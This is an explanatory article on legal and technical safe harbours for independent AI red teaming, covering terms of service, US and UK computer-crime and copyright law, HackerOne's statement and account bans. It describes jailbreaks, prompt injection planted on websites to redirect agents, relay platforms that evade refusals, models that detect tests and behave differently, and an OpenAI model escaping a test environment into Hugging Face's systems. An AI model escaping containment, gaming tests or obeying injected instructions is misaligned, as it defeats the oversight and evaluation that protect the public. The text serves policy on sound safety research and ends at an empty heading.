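# Safe harbours and fair access for independent AI safety research

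## What is research access to AI models, and why is it disputed?

Research access is any arrangement that lets people outside an AI company study its models, such as an account, a special connection or, occasionally, desk space in the company's office. The models are mostly large general-purpose systems, such as those behind OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, which answer questions, write software and increasingly carry out long tasks with little supervision. A model's developer, the company that builds and controls it, tests it before release. Outside researchers also test it, because the developer may miss a danger or have reasons to keep quiet about one. These researchers usually depend on tools that the developer supplies and can take away, and most disputes about research access come from that dependence.

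### How people reach a model

Most people use a model through an app. Programmers more often use an application programming interface (API), through which their own software sends text to the model and receives the reply. This lets a researcher put thousands of questions to the model automatically. Either way, the model runs on the developer's computers and the user sees only the inputs and outputs. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) calls this black-box access. White-box access includes the model's weights, which are the numbers learned in training that determine how it behaves, and its activations, which are the intermediate values it computes while handling a particular input. It also lets a tester fine-tune the model, which means training it further, for instance to see what it can be made to do.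 Grey-box access falls in between, and might include the probabilities that the model assigns to each possible next word, but not the weights.

Some developers publish their models' weights. Anyone can download Meta's Llama 3.3, for example, and examine it on their own computers. The disputes mostly concern models whose developers keep the weights private.

A developer also has much that customers never see, including unreleased models, training environments, the software that monitors its own AI agents, and staff who know where the problems are. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, observe that outside evaluators have tested some models before release, but mostly through an API and without access to the developer's live internal systems. Some risks, however, depend on how a developer uses and supervises its models internally. They propose embedded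 assessments, in which outsiders get employee-like access to the developer's systems, staff and documents. Such access is rare, and *Frontier AI Auditing*, a January 2026 survey of the field, found that most evaluators had only the same access as the public.

### Terms of service and red teaming

Users who open an account accept the developer's terms of service, which are a contract. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) explains how this contract works together with the usage policy, which sets out what users may do with the model. Usage policies generally forbid attempts to draw out a range of harmful outputs, including some that are legal. A user who breaks the policy also breaks the contract, and the developer can then close the account or sue. Developers wrote these rules to stop people who want help with fraud or malware.

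They also cover red teaming. In computer security, a red team is a group that an organisation authorises to attack its own defences as a real adversary would. AI researchers use the term for any deliberate attempt to find a system's flaws by making it fail or misbehave, with or without the developer's consent. A researcher who wants to learn whether a model will explain how to build a weapon has to ask it, and rephrase the question when it refuses, which can look just like an attack in the developer's logs.

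Independent research has produced results that developers could use. Longpre and colleagues list findings from tests of released models, including that safeguards can fail when a request is in a language with little training data, and that users can remove a model's safety training through the developer's own fine-tuning service. But researchers have had accounts suspended without warning, explanation or any chance to appeal. In a post for the Knight First Amendment Institute, several of the Longpre group add that the prospect of losing an account can put people off such research, since they need the account for their other work too. It is hard to say how much research has gone undone for this reason. The 2024 paper's account of the deterrent effect rests largely on informal conversations among its authors and their colleagues.

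AI developers have more control over research access than the owners of earlier technologies did. Anyone can study a search engine without an account, and many social media posts are public, but a leading AI model usually requires an account and shows its answers only to the person who asked.

### Uninvited researchers and invited evaluators

Two groups of outsiders do this testing, and their problems differ enough that a remedy for one may do nothing for the other.

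Uninvited researchers test a released model under only the terms that every user accepts. This large group includes academics, journalists and members of civil society groups. They can already use the model, so their main need is assurance that honest testing will not get them banned or sued.

Invited evaluators are organisations that a developer gives access to a model under an agreement, often before its release. Examples include METR, a nonprofit that assesses what AI systems can do and how they behave, and SecureBio, which tests models' knowledge of biology. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, Andrew Freedman, who heads the nonprofit Fathom, estimated that there are a few dozen worldwide. These evaluators have little reason to fear a lawsuit for attacking a model when its developer has asked them to. Their difficulties are getting enough access and time, and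 staying independent of a company whose goodwill they need to be invited again. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) describes developers as largely deciding what gets assessed, who does the testing, who pays and what the public learns. The contracts are typically confidential and written separately for each job, according to *Frontier AI Auditing*, so outsiders can rarely check the terms.

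In a researcher access programme, a developer invites applications and gives successful applicants permission, and perhaps extra access, for a particular study. Longpre and colleagues complain that admission can depend on knowing someone at the company and that other applicants may never hear back.

### What "safe harbour" means

The usual proposal for protecting uninvited researchers is a safe harbour, which has two parts. A legal safe harbour is a promise, or a law, that good-faith research meeting stated conditions will not lead to legal action. "Good faith" has a fairly settled meaning in security, where the US Department of Justice defines it as testing in order to find or fix a flaw, taking steps to avoid harming anyone, and using the results mainly to make things safer. One example of such a promise is the *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement* from HackerOne, which runs a platform for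 bug bounties, the rewards that companies pay to people who report flaws. A company that adopts the statement gives good-faith AI research a limited exemption from any conflicting terms of service and promises not to sue the researcher.

A technical safe harbour is a developer's promise that researchers will not lose access for good-faith research and that there is a way to reverse mistakes. It is needed alongside a promise not to sue, because a company that never sues can still suspend a researcher or drastically slow their queries. The technical promise is harder to keep because a developer can investigate before deciding whether to sue, but has to decide about a suspicious account while the prompts are still arriving.

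"Safe harbour" also has an unrelated use in AI policy, where it can mean a liability shield that protects a developer in lawsuits if it has met some standard. The two meanings are easy to confuse in debates about legislation. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) added a footnote to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* clarifying that their safe harbour was for researchers.

### The case for outsiders, and the developers' worries

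The California report, which Governor Gavin Newsom requested in September 2024, argues for outside testing because developers cannot disclose what they do not know, and cannot fully understand such a fast-spreading technology on their own. Outsiders bring scale, diversity and independence. Thousands of people are willing to look for risks, far more than any company employs or hires. Developers' staff tend to come from certain places and backgrounds, often very different from those of the people whom AI harms most, so a wider range of testers will notice different failures. Outsiders also have no commercial or contractual ties to the company whose product they are judging.

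These are mostly strengths of uninvited researchers. Bommasani and colleagues class contractors as "second-party" evaluators and reserve "third-party" for people without such ties. Much of the other literature uses "third party" for both groups, so an argument for one can easily be used to support the other. A developer that admits three carefully chosen organisations may gain much expertise, but it does not gain a large number of testers, and its evaluators have signed a contract. People with ordinary accounts, however many there are, cannot find out whether a company's internal monitoring works.

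More testers do not guarantee better tests. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how humans could lose control of AI, told NPR that it is very hard to be sure a result shows much beyond the test's specific setting. Evaluators also worry that models increasingly detect tests and change their behaviour to pass them. Both problems limit what anyone should conclude when a test finds nothing wrong, but neither is a reason to keep outsiders away.

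Charnock and colleagues' January paper on levels of access sets out several reasons for developers to be cautious. The most obvious is misuse. Evaluators sometimes work with a version of a model that does not refuse requests, and a dishonest evaluator could use it to plan a cyberattack. Someone might also leak the methods for getting round a model's safeguards. Even grey-box access can reveal trade secrets, because a skilled analyst can work back from the model's word probabilities to facts about its size and design, and an evaluator that works for several competitors may unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. Supervising all this takes up time that staff need for other work. The later paper on embedded assessments adds that developers may also worry, though they are perhaps less likely to say so, that visitors will uncover improprieties that damage the developer's reputation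 or expose it to legal risk.

Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports Anthropic's position that some information about its safety work could help malicious actors and that some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Even the METR staff whom Anthropic has given employee-like access may not see details of its models' architecture.

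Misuse is the serious concern with uninvited researchers, because the developer often doesn't know who they are. Trade secrets and staff time matter much more with invited evaluators, whose identity the developer knows but who see far more. Charnock and colleagues think confidentiality agreements, supervised rooms and technical controls can probably contain the risks from invited evaluators, as they do in other industries. That seems plausible for evaluators working on site, but some of the technical tools meant to give deep access without exposing secrets are not yet efficient enough to rely on at scale.

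### From security research to the promises of 2026

The same dispute arose earlier in software security, where companies threatened and sued academics who probed their products. The field only gradually acquired reporting channels, bug bounties and legal protection. In 2022 the Department of Justice announced that it would no longer seek charges against good-faith security researchers under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US anti-hacking law, as CyberScoop recounts. AI had no equivalent. In July 2023 leading AI companies pledged at the White House to encourage outsiders to find and report problems, but almost a year later the Federation of American Scientists judged that few had done so. In March 2024 more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking for a legal safe harbour for good-faith research and for fairer access, with independent reviewers handling researchers'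 applications. The letter came out alongside the paper by Longpre and colleagues. OpenAI had already widened its safe harbour to cover some research on model safety after seeing an early draft of their proposal. Even so, Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025), a brief by some of the same researchers, found that no major developer offered comprehensive protection. HackerOne's statement followed in 2026.

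Attention then shifted to invited evaluators. In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and in September the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI promised independent evaluators employee-like access. That same month, six companies committed to outside audits in the voluntary White House Accord, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reports. Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR in October, and in November OpenAI named four organisations that would work inside the company. None of these measures was aimed at uninvited researchers. The November 2026 paper *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* still lists lost access and legal threats among the risks of probing a model, though it cites the 2024 safe harbour paper for this.

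All of these arrangements raise three questions. The first is how much access a tester needs, since a black-box account is easy and fairly safe to provide but hides much of the model. The second is how far a developer should have to let researchers push a live system, and what they may do with a working attack once they have one. The third is who should decide. The 2024 letter asked for independent reviewers partly to "mitigate the concern of companies selecting their own evaluators", as quoted in DailyAI's *Researchers join open letter advocating for independent AI evaluations* (2024). When OpenAI announced its four assessors, Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objected that in many cases the company would approve each member of the research teams and could choose which of its staff they spoke to.

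## What legal risk does an uninvited researcher run, and what promise would remove it?

A researcher who tests a released model without an invitation could be sued for breach of contract, and sued or even prosecuted under computer-crime and copyright law. Each risk comes from a different rule, so a company has to make a different promise to remove each one. US law matters most because it governs many of the leading developers.

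There is much more evidence that researchers fear lawsuits over testing than that companies file them. Longpre and colleagues knew of account suspensions at four companies, but their 2024 paper describes no lawsuit over testing. The closest example is an argument OpenAI made as the defendant in a copyright case brought by the New York Times. OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the case, alleging that the newspaper's research into its model amounted to hacking. Safety researchers use much the same methods, so they could reasonably wonder whether OpenAI would call their work hacking too.

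### Breach of contract

Breach of contract is probably the easiest of these claims to prove, since red teaming usually does break the terms of service. It is probably also the least financially harmful to the researcher, because a company that sues for breach can normally recover only what the breach cost it, and a paying customer's forbidden prompts cost it very little.

Having to defend a lawsuit at all is the worse threat. In 2023 X, formerly Twitter, sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that had collected posts to study hate speech on the platform, partly for breaking its terms of service. A federal judge dismissed the case the following March and called it an attempt to punish the group for its speech. By then the group had spent nearly eight months defending itself. Longpre and colleagues cite a news report from November 2023 that more than 100 researchers had stopped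 studying X for fear that its owner, Elon Musk, might sue them.

Vague terms add to the worry. Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) gives the example of bans on "reverse engineering" and "automatic data collection", which could be read broadly enough to cover much ordinary flaw-hunting. Longpre and colleagues quote the December 2023 terms of Midjourney, an image-generation company, which warned users that if their deliberate copyright infringement cost it money, "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You". They read this as a deterrent to research into copyright. Researchers who download a model can still be bound by its developer's terms. Under the licence for Meta's Llama 2, users could lose their rights to the model if its outputs became part of an intellectual property lawsuit.

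Breach of contract is the simplest legal risk to remove, because the company wrote the contract and can waive it. The waiver has to cover the usage policy as well as the terms of service, since the usage policy contains most of the rules that a red teamer breaks.

### The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) of 1986 makes it a crime to access a computer without authorisation or to exceed authorised access. Victims can also sue, usually if they can show losses of at least $5,000 within a year, including the cost of investigating the incident.

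It is unsettled how the Act applies to jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to do what its safety training should prevent. The researcher has an account and sends text through the ordinary channel, so it is hard to identify a break-in. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people exceed their authorised access when they enter parts of a computer that are off limits to them, such as particular files or databases, but not when they use permitted access for a forbidden purpose. On that reading, a researcher looks fairly safe if a prompt only draws out a forbidden answer, but not if it makes an AI agent hand over another customer's files. But the Court left open whether a contract can put part of a computer off limits or only a technical barrier can.

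The risk rises once a company has told a researcher to stay out. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), a federal appeals court held that a firm broke the Act when it kept collecting data from Facebook after receiving a cease-and-desist letter, even though users had given permission. Breaking Facebook's terms alone would not have violated the Act. A researcher who opens a new account after a ban is in a similar position.

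The Justice Department removed part of the criminal risk with a policy in May 2022. It told federal prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research under the CFAA, and not to treat a breach of a website's terms as sufficient for a charge. The second instruction may matter more to people who jailbreak chatbots, since it does not depend on what their research is about.

The policy is an instruction from the department to its own staff, and a later attorney general could withdraw it. It does not bind state prosecutors, who enforce their own states' computer-crime laws, and it does not stop a company from suing.

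Its good-faith protection is also limited to security research, and much AI research is about something else. A researcher who checks whether a model discriminates against job applicants is looking for a flaw, but hardly a security flaw. HackerOne pressed the department to explain how the policy applies to AI. In CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*, the company's chief legal and policy officer, Ilona Cohen, says the policy has made security researchers comfortable doing their testing, but adds that "it doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research". The department had announced in 2024 that it was exploring protection for people who disclose AI flaws, but it had not issued further guidance by January 2026, when Cohen spoke.

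A company can make prosecution under the CFAA harder by publicly authorising good-faith testing in advance. The main offences depend on a lack of authorisation, and the company that runs the computer decides who is authorised to use it. A prosecutor who wanted to charge a researcher for that testing would then have to explain how the access was unauthorised. If the company had only promised not to sue, the prosecutor would not face this added difficulty.

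### Section 1201, and the exemption refused in 2024

Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) of 1998 forbids people to bypass a technical lock that controls access to a copyrighted work, such as software, even if they copy nothing afterwards. A court can award between $200 and $2,500 for each act of circumvention, so a researcher whose script sends thousands of prompts could owe a large sum if each prompt counted as a separate act. Bypassing a lock wilfully and for commercial gain is a crime.

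Every three years the Librarian of Congress can grant temporary exemptions on the advice of the Register of Copyrights. One exemption already covers good-faith security research, but it fits hosted AI models poorly. It applies to a device that the researcher has lawfully acquired, or to a computer whose owner or operator has authorised the work. An uninvited researcher who studies a model on its developer's servers has not acquired the machine and does not have that authorisation.

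The AI exemption began as a petition from Jonathan Weiss, who wanted researchers to be free to investigate bias in generative AI. IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Section 1201 NPRM Includes Petitions for New Exemptions* (2023) quotes his warning that such bias could worsen "systemic issues related to race, gender, ethnicity, and other sensitive factors". Academics and the Hacking Policy Council, which campaigns for legal protection of security research, joined the effort, and the proposal expanded to cover "trustworthiness" research more generally. Members of Congress and the Justice Department wrote to the Copyright Office calling for specific protection for AI research, but the Librarian of Congress refused the exemption in October 2024.

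The Copyright Office refused AI researchers an exemption because they had not shown that section 1201 itself was holding them back, as applicants must. According to Bloomberg Law's *Copyright Office Rejects Hacking Exemption for AI Bias Research*, the Register, Shira Perlmutter, traced their difficulties to other parties' control of online platforms, which copyright law does not govern, and so "an exemption would not ameliorate their concerns". She reached a similar conclusion in the same round about scholars who wanted to pass collections of books and films to colleagues at other universities for computer analysis. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024), she found that the expense of preparing such collections was a greater obstacle than the ban on breaking digital locks, and concluded that the scholars had not shown that the ban caused their difficulty.

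This reasoning helped many researchers nearly as much as an exemption would have. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy, which published an account by advocates who took part, lists three techniques that the Copyright Office considers outside section 1201. They are using jailbreaks and prompt injection (hiding instructions in material that the model will read), opening new accounts after a ban, and getting round limits on how fast researchers can send requests. A researcher threatened under section 1201 for any of these can now cite the Office in reply.

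But the Office's reading is not an exemption, and a court could disagree with it. Even under that reading, the advocates think section 1201 probably still forbids researchers to break encryption or digital rights management for purposes other than security. That would affect someone who wanted to test an encrypted model inside a phone app for bias. The opinion also concerns only section 1201, so a researcher who opens a second account after a ban may be safe under copyright law but still have to worry about *Power Ventures* and the terms of service. Perlmutter seems to have been right about the source of the problem, but her office had no power over it.

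The U.S. Copyright Office has begun a new round of rulemaking on exemptions. Its *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026) gives 28 October 2026 as the date of its notice of proposed rules and 7 December as the deadline for the first comments. Exemptions renewed in this round would run from October 2027 to October 2030. The Register intends to recommend renewing every current exemption except the one for repairing medical devices, which will go through a full review, so the exemption for good-faith security research should continue. The Office has sorted the requests for new or wider exemptions into ten classes. Gayed (2026), in *The Copyright Office Renewed Every Repair Exemption but One*, an investor newsletter, counts 25 such petitions and describes six of the classes, which cover captioning, disc playback, smart televisions, video games (two classes) and repair. None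 of these six is about AI research, though one of the other four might be. Supporters of a new AI petition would have to overcome the Office's view that section 1201 is mostly not the source of their difficulties.

A company can give permission here too, because the statute defines circumvention as getting past a lock "without the authority of the copyright owner", and the company usually owns the copyright in its own software.

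### The same problem in British law

The UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it a crime to access programs or data while knowing that the access is unauthorised. It has no defence for research or the public interest. Someone who probes a system without permission to warn its owner commits the same offence as someone who intends to steal from it, and has to hope that prosecutors decide the case isn't worth bringing.

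Security professionals have campaigned for years to change this. In December 2025 the security minister, Dan Jarvis, said the government was looking at a statutory defence for researchers who meet certain safeguards. That would go further than the American policy of 2022, because a defendant can rely on a statutory defence in court whatever prosecutors think.

Unlike the American law, the British Act gives companies no right to sue, so a promise not to sue removes none of a researcher's exposure under it. Consent removes much more, because access is unauthorised only if the person lacks consent from someone entitled to control that access. As in America, it is unclear whether a customer who jailbreaks a chatbot has gone beyond that consent. A company that wants to protect British researchers should therefore say plainly that it consents.

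### The promise that Longpre and colleagues drafted

The legal safe harbour in Longpre and colleagues' 2024 paper closely matches the legal risks researchers face in the United States. The company promises not to "threaten or bring any legal action" against anyone doing good-faith research who complies with its vulnerability disclosure policy, a published set of rules on what outsiders may test and how they should report what they find. Covering threats is important because a lawyer's letter is often enough to end an unfunded project.

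Four more specific promises follow. The company will not bring a DMCA claim against the researcher for bypassing its technical protections. It will consider the research authorised under the CFAA and similar state laws. It will waive any terms of use and usage policies that interfere with the research, but only for that research. If someone else takes legal action against the researcher, the company will take steps to make it known that the work was done in good faith.

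In the draft, the company promises only not to make a claim under the DMCA, when it could have given permission. The CFAA clause refers to "your security research", although the proposal is meant to protect research that is not about security. A researcher's lawyer would want both changed. The paper's abstract also uses the word "indemnifying", which would normally mean paying researchers' legal costs or damages, but the draft contains no promise to pay anything.

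The main advance in the safe harbour that Longpre and colleagues proposed is its scope. In early 2024, OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta already gave outside researchers some legal protection, but mostly for work on traditional security problems such as unauthorised access to accounts. The proposal would protect research into any behaviour of the system, including everything the usage policy forbids.

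### HackerOne's statement, clause by clause

HackerOne (2026) announced its statement on 20 January 2026. The statement builds on the Gold Standard Safe Harbor, which the firm introduced in 2022 for research on ordinary software.

A company that adopts the new statement first declares that it considers good-faith AI research "to be authorized activity". This is the most valuable phrase in the text because it covers the research as a whole, not just under one statute. HackerOne's *Safe Harbor FAQ* adds that a full statement authorising security research may also help distinguish that research from a data breach under privacy laws. That could help someone who finds that a model reveals personal information from its training data.

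The next clause limits the protection to research that is on an AI system the company owns or controls and is "reported to us while this program is active". A researcher who finds a flaw and publishes it without telling the company is apparently not covered. It is less clear whether the clause covers someone who finds nothing wrong and so sees nothing to report, or whose study is half finished when the company ends the programme. A cautious researcher would send in a report early in either case.

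Three promises follow:

- The company exempts the research "on a limited basis" from any terms of service or acceptable use policy that might interfere with it. This deals with the contract.
- It will not bring legal action against the researcher or report them, even for bypassing technological measures that protect the system. Longpre and colleagues' draft has no promise against reporting. This one presumably covers reports to the police, and it matters because a prosecutor will often learn of an intrusion only from the victim.
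- If someone else takes legal action, the company will take steps to make known that the research was done in good faith, but only if the researcher asks and only as far as it has the information. This amounts to a character reference, and does not pay for a lawyer.

The definition of good faith follows the Justice Department's, but extends it from security flaws to any "potential flaw, vulnerability, or unintended outcome", which covers most of what AI researchers look for. However, researchers must use what they learn primarily to promote the safety or security of the system or "those who use such AI system", and many people whom an AI model harms do not use it. The artist whose account Midjourney repeatedly suspended was studying whether its model plagiarised other people's pictures, which concerns artists and film studios more than Midjourney's customers. Similarly, a job applicant rejected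 by an employer's model is not a user of that model. A sympathetic company would probably treat research on either harm as good faith, but the wording would allow a company to refuse.

The statement also lists conduct that "may be inconsistent" with good faith, including withholding findings until someone pays, causing unnecessary damage, taking sensitive data, and copying the system to build a competing product. It advises anyone unsure whether a plan is acceptable to ask the company first. That is sensible for most security tests, but awkward for a researcher who suspects the company doesn't want the question studied.

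### Who has adopted it?

No major developer offered comprehensive protection when Stanford HAI looked in early 2025. Developers can now offer broad legal protection by adopting HackerOne's statement instead of drafting their own. Participating companies show a banner on their HackerOne profiles, so researchers can check one company at a time, but CyberScoop's report on the launch doesn't name any AI developer that had signed up.

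The nearest equivalent from a leading developer may still be OpenAI's own safe harbour, which it widened in 2024 to include "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research". Longpre and colleagues welcomed the change but thought its scope ambiguous. Anthropic's disclosure policy, as CyberScoop described it in January 2026, defines good faith more narrowly than HackerOne does. The researcher must test information systems "for the sole purpose" of finding a reportable vulnerability, and do no more than is needed to prove it exists. This suits a sociologist much less well than someone who has found a hole in a website, because the sociologist may need to send thousands of prompts to measure how often a model gives biased answers, and has no single vulnerability to prove.

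CyberScoop wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic had tightly controlled their security research programmes. OpenAI selects the members of its red-teaming network and decides which of them to use, some for as little as five to ten hours a year. Neither company answered the reporter's questions. The promises that both made later in 2026 concerned invited evaluators, so the Stanford finding probably still holds.

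### What a company cannot promise away

A company cannot stop a prosecutor from bringing charges. Its permission can undercut an access charge, which depends on a lack of authorisation, but some crimes do not depend on permission. Longpre and colleagues point out that in some jurisdictions it can be illegal to knowingly ask a model for certain kinds of content, whatever the purpose, particularly with image and video generators. Sexual images of children are the obvious example. No developer can make it lawful to produce them to test its safeguards, so an uninvited researcher may have to leave one of the most important safeguards untested. The paper recommends that governments issue clear guidance or, where appropriate, create safe harbours, and notes that a guarantee against criminal liability may need legislation.

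A company also cannot waive other people's rights. HackerOne's text states that an adopting company cannot authorise research on anyone else's systems, and that third parties "are not bound by this safe harbor statement". In 2024, most research on chatbots involved typing text and reading the answer, so it affected few third parties. AI agents now read email, visit websites and make purchases. If a researcher plants hidden instructions on a shopping site to see whether an agent will follow them, the agent's developer can waive its own claims, but the shop can still sue, and so can a customer whose data the agent picks up. A careful researcher would build a mock shop instead, though the test would be somewhat less realistic.

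### Does a safe harbour give attackers a defence?

A developer might worry that anyone it caught extracting dangerous material would claim to be a researcher. Longpre and colleagues reply that the protection depends on conduct, which people can examine afterwards. It is open to everyone but does not cover anyone who breaks the law or the disclosure rules. They borrow this argument from an earlier proposal for research on social media, according to which such a safe harbour would not enable any more malicious use.

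The reply is strong where lawsuits are concerned. To claim protection under HackerOne's statement, an attacker would have to report the flaw to the company, which could then fix it. A criminal who makes money from a working jailbreak would therefore have little reason to report it. Somebody who needed the jailbreak only once, to get instructions for a weapon, could report it afterwards without losing anything. But such a person has failed the test of good faith by using the information to cause harm, and in any case has more to fear from the criminal law than from a claim for breach of contract. Developers also give up little by forgoing lawsuits, which are slow and do little to stop attackers, who are often anonymous or abroad. The objection is stronger against a promise to keep accounts open, because an attacker can use an open account.

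In Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI’s Flaws*, the researcher Ruth Appel says that such frameworks work well in high-stakes cybersecurity. This is encouraging, but a security flaw is usually easier to recognise and fix than a model's tendency to discuss pathogens.

When legal protection is conditional, its strength depends on who judges whether the researcher met the conditions. In 2024 Meta and Anthropic both reserved "final and sole discretion" to decide whether someone was acting in good faith. A promise on those terms gives little protection to the researchers who most need it, those whose findings embarrass the company. Longpre and colleagues call removing this discretion the most important condition of a legal safe harbour.

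HackerOne's text has no such reservation, but it doesn't name another judge either, so the company decides first and a court has the final say if the company sues. The researcher could show the court the published promise and would have a respectable argument for enforcing it, but would already be paying for a defence. Stanford CRFM suggests a better default, which is to protect researchers unless there is evidence that they broke the company's rules of engagement. The company would then need evidence to withdraw protection, and researchers would not have to prove good intentions. An outside arbiter could also settle disputes before they reached court, but neither model text provides for one in legal disputes.

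### Invited evaluators sign a contract instead

Invited evaluators mostly don't need a public safe harbour, because they get permission in a signed agreement before the work starts. The agreement can list the systems, methods and dates, so there should be little argument over whether a jailbreak was authorised. The developer also doesn't have to judge a stranger's good faith from a log of prompts.

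Invited evaluators risk breaching their own agreement with the developer. They might use a method it did not allow, keep data for too long, or reveal something the developer considers confidential. An uninvited researcher who has seen only a model's public answers usually holds no company secrets, but an evaluator who has read internal documents may hold many, and could owe far more in damages for a careless sentence in a report. Invited evaluators therefore need a clause that protects honest mistakes and agreed forms of publication, and limits the damages the developer can claim.

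The evaluator can also bargain for financial protection, which the public texts leave out. If a model got into another company's systems during an evaluator's test, as OpenAI's models did at Hugging Face, that company might sue both the evaluator and the developer, since their agreement would not bind it. A small nonprofit could not easily survive such a suit. An indemnity, under which the developer agreed to cover such claims, would protect it far better than a promise to speak up for its good faith. It is hard to say how many evaluators have obtained one, because their contracts are secret.

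## How can researchers be spared account bans without sheltering attackers?

Invited evaluators usually have a contract that protects their access as well as their legal position. An uninvited researcher has an ordinary account, which the developer's abuse-detection system monitors. If the system flags the researcher's prompts, the developer can close the account without going to court.

### Why filters mistake researchers for attackers

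A developer with millions of users can't have staff read every prompt, so it relies largely on classifiers, which are automated filters trained to recognise signs of misuse. Classifiers work from what an account sends, which reveals little about the sender's purpose. A red teamer and a criminal may both use a script to send hundreds of versions of the same forbidden request.

The overlap also affects people who are not testing AI. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes cybersecurity as "inherently dual use", because the skills that help a security team find and fix a flaw also help an attacker exploit it. Biology has the same problem, and Anthropic warned in August 2026 that sophisticated attackers make dangerous tasks look like ordinary research.

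Expertise no longer separates researchers from attackers either. Anthropic studied 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse from March 2025 onwards, and concluded that the riskiest users stood out less for their technical skill than for orchestration, roughly how well they got the AI to run the many steps of an attack together. It has since expanded its detection to cover such behaviour. But researchers testing whether a model can run an attack by itself have to build a similar set-up, so better filters for serious attackers may also catch more researchers.

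### How the fear of a ban changes research

Longpre and colleagues report that many researchers wait to see what others can do without being banned and stay within those limits, because a ban can also end their other projects. Some choose milder attacks than the ones they think important, or test text when images or software tools would reveal more. Much of the work has also focused on downloadable models such as Llama 2, because nobody can lock researchers out of a model on their own computers.

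Longpre and colleagues point out that these informal observations leave out anyone who was put off entirely. They also say that OpenAI often enforced its usage policy laxly, so the fear may have been greater than the risk. Researchers had no good way to tell, because in 2024 most of the seven companies they examined did not explain their enforcement decisions to users.

### Who has lost an account?

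The best-documented case is still that of Reid Southen, a film concept artist whom Midjourney repeatedly suspended. Southen and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus showed that Midjourney's image generator could closely copy frames from well-known films. Longpre and colleagues, whose paper Southen co-wrote, say that unrefunded fees for suspended accounts soon add up to hundreds of dollars, and that blanket bans on credit cards and email addresses make it hard to start again. They also knew of suspensions at OpenAI, Anthropic and Inflection, but withheld most details to protect the researchers' anonymity.

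The bans that companies have publicised more recently are harder to judge. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers accounts the company acted against between December 2025 and August 2026, including five cases in biology. In one, described in Singh's *Anthropic says it blocked AI use linked to biological weapons research* (2026), a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude while planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals and spreads through the air. This work could help scientists spot a dangerous strain early if one emerged naturally, or help someone make one. Anthropic called the research clearly dual use and banned the accounts.

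The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* reports that Anthropic withheld the scientists' names partly because it was unsure of their aims. So the company was willing to ban people without being certain they meant harm. It had grounds for suspicion, because the scientists had got round its regional restrictions and disguised the purpose of their work. Few good-faith testers would do both, though one who reopened an account after a ban might look similar.

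Another of the five cases shows that a ban may do little to stop a determined user. Anthropic blocked a request for help with a grant application for research to make the chikungunya virus more transmissible and better at evading the immune system. The request came through an intermediary platform that hid its users' locations and, when Claude rejected a prompt, passed it to more permissive models. Anthropic banned the accounts and helped take down the relay networks, but Singh writes that the operator later returned with fresh identities. Researchers who publish under their own names can't do that so easily, so bans may harm them more than the attackers they are meant to stop.

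Even a leading AI company can lose its access. In August 2025, WIRED's *Anthropic Revokes OpenAI's Access to Claude* reported that Anthropic had cut OpenAI off for breaking its terms of service. Anthropic complained that OpenAI's technical staff had been using its coding tools ahead of the launch of GPT-5, while OpenAI replied that companies routinely evaluate one another's systems. Anthropic said it would still give OpenAI access for benchmarking and safety evaluations. That exception was fairly easy to make for a single, well-known customer, but an unknown academic flagged by a classifier has nobody to negotiate with.

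### What Longpre and colleagues proposed

The technical safe harbour in the 2024 paper is meant to give that academic some of the same consideration. The company promises to make "all reasonable efforts" not to penalise accounts for good-faith research that follows its disclosure policy. It also promises not to restrict research for being against the company's interests, to offer an access programme with independent and timely review and a transparent appeal when it restricts an account, and to reinstate researchers it has wrongly penalised.

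"All reasonable efforts" is a weaker commitment than the proposal's legal one, probably unavoidably, because a company can always choose not to sue but cannot guarantee that a filter will never make a mistake. The promise therefore depends on the review, which could happen before the research starts or after a suspension.

Longpre and colleagues propose that developers let trusted outside organisations, such as universities, government bodies and nonprofits, approve researchers' accounts in advance. Each organisation would get its own API keys, the codes that identify a customer's software to the developer. It would decide which researchers could use them and answer for any misuse, which the developer could trace to the keys. The University of Michigan had already played a similar role for academics studying Meta's user data. An organisation can check things that a classifier cannot, such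 as whether a person works in a laboratory and has a study plan.

The scheme would fail if companies chose only a handful of friendly partners. Longpre and colleagues suggest that the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, a US programme that shares computing and data with researchers, should help assemble the network. But a university that is liable for its researchers' misuse may turn down the riskiest studies or anyone it doesn't employ. For example, Southen, an artist investigating plagiarism, might have struggled to find a sponsor.

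Companies that won't share control over access could instead let researchers appeal suspensions. They would publish their criteria, respond within a fixed time and explain each decision, ideally with outsiders reviewing the appeals. The explanation matters because an appeal is little use to someone who hasn't been told what they did wrong. Longpre and colleagues found evidence of an appeals process at only three of the seven companies, including Midjourney, which suspended researchers most often.

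### A worked example

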